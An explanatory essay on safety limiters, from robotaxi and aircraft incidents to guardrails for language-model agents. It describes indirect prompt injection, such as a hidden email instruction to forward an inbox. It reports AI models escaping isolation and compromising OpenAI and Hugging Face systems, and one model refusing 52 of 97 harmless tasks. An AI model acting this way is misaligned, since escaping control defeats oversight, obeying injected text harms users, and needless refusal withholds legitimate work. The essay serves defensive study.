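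The car's collision monitor had wrongly registered an impact from the side. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two other errors found by the engineering consultancy Exponent: the car failed to detect where the woman was, and it incorrectly determined its own position on the road. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the area where she was lying.

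Pulling over is often a reasonable fallback if the car can still drive, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another collision. According to Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, a Cruise car with a moderately serious fault would pull over to a safe place, while one that had lost its main driving system would stop in its lane. Engineers call the intended result a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term refers only to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and it was not minimal when there was a person under the car.

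A different monitor stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made a front wheel spin, and the software registered a fault in the car's ability to move. It did not detect that someone was trapped. Without this stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The simple check on whether the wheels were behaving as expected was useful because it did not depend on the mistaken assessment of the collision.

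Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over and nobody could intervene in time. A rule that kept the car stationary until one of them had checked the scene would have had very small drawbacks by comparison. Koopman recommends at least a brief wait for remote help after a collision, and argues that a car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone who may be underneath.

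Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. Its early reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, so the commissioned reports are valuable. However, they are partly redacted, and Koopman suggests assuming that they present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

### Stopping everywhere at once

Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. A car that stops and waits for help avoids the mistake Cruise's car made, but hundreds of cars doing this at once can cause a different problem.

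On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to continue, and waited for the answer. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood at junctions and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening.

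The monitors correctly detected that the lights were out, and each car's wait was harmless by itself. The problem arose because the cars shared one queue for remote help. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. They might normally receive two a minute and answer each immediately. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait five minutes for an answer. Stopped cars also block other vehicles, including those trying to get around them.

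In the simple break-even calculation, every false alarm does the same amount of harm, but here each stop did more harm when more of the other cars had stopped. Testing one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would not have revealed this. A designer would need to simulate a traffic-light outage that affects the whole fleet at once, with a realistic number of remote staff, and choose what a car should do when none of them answers. People at the scene also need a way to move a stopped car, particularly if it is blocking an ambulance.

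Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. That reduces the queue of requests, but it also makes a remote worker less likely to catch the mistake if a car misjudges an unlit junction.

### Hard limits and limits a pilot can push through

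The aircraft accidents raise the question of whether operators should be able to override a limiter directly. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed while the protection is working. Boeing uses soft limits on aircraft such as the 777. The controls resist if the pilot banks too steeply or flies too slowly, but the pilot can continue by applying more force.

The case for hard limits is strongest when the pilot has no time to fly carefully. With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will keep the aircraft just short of a stall. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull. When an Airbus A320 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines, the hard limit let the captain pull fully back without stalling. The same software reduced the aircraft's response to the stick in the final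 seconds, which may have made the impact harder.

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power and the crew lost control. The pilots' recovery subjected the aircraft to about five times the force of gravity, roughly twice its design limit. It was badly damaged but landed safely. A hard load limit might have prevented the pilots from pulling out as sharply, but a limit on bank angle might have stopped the roll that led to the dive.

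Hard limits can also affect what pilots expect. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. The readings became unreliable, so the flight computers turned off the stall protection. A pilot kept pulling back on the sidestick, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Possible reasons for the pilot's actions include confusion over the warnings and instruments, and the habit of flying an aircraft that normally can't stall. A limiter that shuts down when its sensors fail avoids the error that caused the Qantas dives, but it leaves the crew unprotected when their own instruments are also unreliable.

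The 737 MAX accidents don't clearly favour hard or soft limits. The pilots could oppose MCAS and disconnect it, as the soft-limit principle requires, but this was of little use to crews who did not know what they were fighting. Being able to disengage a limiter helps only if people can recognise that the limiter has failed, find the control and still manage the machine afterwards. Hard limits also need a way to be disengaged, as the Lufthansa crew showed when they disabled their protection by turning off an air-data unit. A clearly marked switch would be easier to use under pressure, though a confused crew could also use it when the limiter was right.

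Accident reports can't settle the dispute because they don't include the accidents that limiters prevent. The design flaw behind Qantas 72 caused one accident in 28 million flight hours. If Airbus's stall protection prevented one fatal stall per million flight hours, it would have prevented 28 over the same period. The one-per-million rate is hypothetical, and the true rate could be much lower or higher.

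## Tests and incidents with software agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Each action is a *tool call*, a structured command such as "send an email to this address with this text" or "pay this seller this amount". The model receives the result and chooses the next call, often repeating this for many steps without a person watching.

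The calculations that stopped the car short of the wall don't carry over to a software agent. No equation predicts the consequences of an email, and whether a command does harm depends on what it means. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent sending an email. The call is legitimate if the user asked the agent to send Alice an update, but it may be leaking private data if the user only asked for a summary of unread mail.

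In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the language model follows them as if they came from the user.

Software agents are easier to limit than cars in one respect. Shi and colleagues build on the fact that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, each with a name and clearly separated arguments. A limiter can therefore read each command exactly, without a noisy sensor.

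### A purchasing agent with a daily cap

Suppose a small clinic has an agent that buys its supplies. A limiter intercepts every tool call and applies these rules:

1. Refuse a purchase from any seller who is not on the approved list.
2. Refuse a purchase that would take the day's total above 200 dollars.
3. Refer any other purchase above 100 dollars to a person.
4. Allow all remaining purchases, as well as searches, reading the clinic's inbox, cancelling orders and messaging approved sellers.
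5. Refuse everything else.

A limiter caps a clinic's purchasing agent at 200 dollars a day. By noon the agent has spent 150 dollars. The limiter blocks a 60-dollar thermometer, which would bring the total to 210, but allows one for 45. Nothing the agent reads or writes can change the cap or how the limiter adds up spending, so even an attacker who fully controls the agent can spend at most 200 dollars a day of the clinic's money on purchases.

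The bound holds only if the limiter counts tax, delivery and later subscription charges, and adds each order to the total before sending it. If it adds orders only afterward, two 90-dollar orders sent at the same moment could both pass a 200-dollar daily limit when the total is 100, bringing it to 280. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can spend 400 dollars within a few minutes around the reset, and 6,000 in a month when nobody checks the accounts.

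The cap also does not prevent harm that costs no money. The agent is allowed to read the inbox and message sellers, so it can send a patient's letter to a seller without breaking a rule.

A series of permitted steps can do damage too. Suppose the agent finds cheaper gloves and cancels the existing order, but the limiter blocks the new purchase because of the cap. The clinic has no gloves on the way, partly because the limiter stopped the agent halfway. A better limiter would check both steps before allowing the first, much as Black-Box Simplex checks a whole plan before a vehicle starts on it.

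### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and an enforcement

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. In its main example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The agent can send 100 dollars to the user's son Bob without interruption, but has to ask before paying a new colleague who is also named Bob.

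Other rules stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or tell the language model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is not a fixed limit, because an attacker who has misled the model once may mislead it again.

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 requests for risky code in 25 categories, such as reading sensitive files or installing untrusted software. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the requests, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 percent. Almost two thirds of the unflagged programs came from two categories where inspection showed that the agent had not written the requested bug. In the other 23 categories, the rules flagged 91 percent of the programs.

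The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Every request in the benchmark was meant to be risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, which favours the limiter.

SafeAgentBench, which tests a simulated household robot, also includes safe tasks. The robot carried out as many as 79 percent of the dangerous instructions in some categories without the rules, and none with them. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

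Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds. When a person has to be asked, the delay depends on how quickly they answer. Wang and colleagues don't name the models that operated the agents, so their results are hard to compare with results from current models.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. These rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in new cases, but some were too broad or too narrow. One rule, meant to prevent damage from poured liquids, banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. Some file rules protected only the files named in the examples.

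### Progent: permissions for each task

Handwritten rules have to suit every task the agent might receive. The clinic can't forbid email because some tasks need it, even though most don't. Progent gives each task its own list of permissions. A language model writes the list from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the list. It checks the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, the agent receives a message explaining the refusal and can try another way to finish the task.

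The agent may need more permissions partway through a task. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks it to follow the instructions in an email. The first list of permissions allows only a search for that email. The instructions are to post a summary of the user's recent mail to Slack, a messaging service, so the language model proposes a longer list that lets the agent read mail and post messages.

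A *solver*, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the new list allows any call that the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once. For example, one of the recent emails might contain a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. This may cause the language model to propose permission to send email, but the solver will detect the extra permission, and the change will need approval.

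Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. With Claude Sonnet 4 on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

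In the main tests, the system automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee requires someone to refuse bad requests, so the low attack rates in these tests are empirical results that the guarantee does not imply. When the researchers simulated a careful reviewer, no attacks succeeded, but they had assumed that this reviewer would reject malicious recipients and unrestricted payments. The reviewer would have had little work, because only 6 percent of the proposed changes needed approval.

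The paper gives no figure for the added delay. The delay is probably longer than AgentSpec's few milliseconds, because a language model has to decide after each tool call whether the list needs to change.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions a task needs. If a seller plants text that causes the clinic's agent to buy the seller's thermometer instead of a better one, Progent's rules still allow the purchase. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

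### CaMeL: keeping track of untrusted data

To stop the clinic's agent from sending a patient's letter to a seller, the limiter needs to know where the text of the message came from. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps track of this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no text from outside, and writes a short program that contains all the tool calls.
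2. A second model, which can't call tools, processes outside text, for example by summarising an email.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records which sources each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy, such as one that forbids sending anything from the inbox to a seller.

A hidden instruction in an email can distort the summary or affect which planned branch the program follows, but it can't add a step.

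The drawback is that the planning model has to write the whole program before any tool has returned results. Without a description of every tool's output format, it has to guess what the results will look like, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable performance.

#### A retest on newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues retested CaMeL on five models in October 2026. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passed work to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for calendars. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. They left out the policies in step 4, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from outside text.

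| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no limiter | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that got through CaMeL succeeded when one agent handed work to another. The first agent kept the outside text away from its own planning model but then included it in a request to the second agent, which trusted the whole request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that the whole system is safe if several agents call one another and any tool returns untrusted data. Their extension sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions.

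CaMeL also lowered the number of tasks completed. On a separate benchmark of 112 multi-step professional tasks, adding it to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the extension lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

With GPT-5.5, the limiter therefore reduced the number of completed tasks without preventing any attacks that the benchmark could measure. In the break-even model, this is the case where the operator has become too good for the limiter to provide a net benefit. But the benchmark may understate the danger, because its attacks don't adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against every frontier model tested. Even for the benchmark's own attacks, zero successes in 949 attacks is compatible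 with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent, or about four in every 1,000.

Newer models can also refuse harmless tasks when no limiter is in place. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted AgentDojo, possibly because the environment resembled a security test.

### Steering towards a safe outcome

A refusal can itself do harm, as with the clinic's gloves. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model steering a car towards an obstacle. If the limiter only blocks the model's output, the car crashes. The paper's limiter, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety.

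ReGuard defines failure by the outcomes of the agent's actions, not by the wording of its output. For a shopping agent, the safety margin is the budget minus the cart total. A small language model, trained with reinforcement learning, reads a description of the situation and estimates the reachability value (the lowest future margin under the best possible decisions). ReGuard intervenes when the value for the agent's proposed action is too low.

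In the shopping test, the agent had a $50 budget and a few steps to change the contents of a cart before an automatic checkout. From eight starting carts, the small model stayed within the budget five times before this training and seven times after it. GPT-4o also stayed within it seven times, without special training. Eight carts are too few for a reliable comparison.

A fixed cap at the checkout would have kept all eight within the budget by blocking payment for an over-budget cart, but the user would have received nothing. ReGuard is meant to produce an order the user can afford. A designer could use both, with the cap as a last check in case ReGuard's steering fails.

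In the larger driving test, the agent read a description of the road and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. When ReGuard made all the decisions, the car reached its goal in 77 percent of runs, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A similar method that received exact positions instead of text reached 85 percent.

Pandya and colleagues also placed ReGuard around three small Llama models and compared it with a monitor that only stopped the agent. More cars reached their goal with ReGuard. The other monitor had the fewest crashes, but only because it could end the simulation just before an impact, which is impossible on a road. Adding a recovery policy to that monitor helped little because it checked only one step ahead and so detected danger too late.

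ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions after which its recovery policy failed.

It also needs a simulator that reliably reports harm during training, which Pandya and colleagues consider an open problem for many kinds of agent. A program can easily add up the prices in a shopping cart, but it is much harder to simulate what happens after an agent sends the wrong attachment to a client.

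### When the boundary fails

A proof that holds for any operator still assumes that every command passes through the limiter. A network that steers a car normally has no other route to the wheels, but a software agent may be able to bypass the limiter by finding flaws in the barriers around it, which are also software. Even without an attack, a limiter may not cover every command. Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it then can't check tools built into the agent.

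In July 2026, such barriers failed during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models bypassed controls designed to isolate them from the internet. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were running with reduced safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in separate test environments coordinated over several days.

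The boundaries that failed were in the systems that should have contained the models, so the incident didn't test rules like AgentSpec's. But those rules rely on the same kind of isolation, since an agent with another route to the internet can avoid making the call that the limiter checks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a suitable monitor but wasn't using it to stop these agents, much as the car in Tempe had a second emergency brake that was switched off.

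The technical report sets out a plan with several new limits:

- restrictions on network connections and access across all research systems
- confined environments for running code, with more than one layer of protection
- regular automated security tests
- more monitoring and alerts, including checks on the reasoning that models write out before they act
- a central process for responding to incidents

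Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring, which now has several stages and escalates possible problems automatically.

OpenAI is also developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a letter to two members of Congress that Paganini (2026) describes in *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*. An automatic shutdown could stop an agent before staff have read an alert. False alarms would do little harm in a security test, because researchers can run the test again. They would do more harm if the agent were halfway through moving a company's records to a new system. Stopping the language model may not be enough, because programs it has already started can keep running and any passwords it has obtained will still work.
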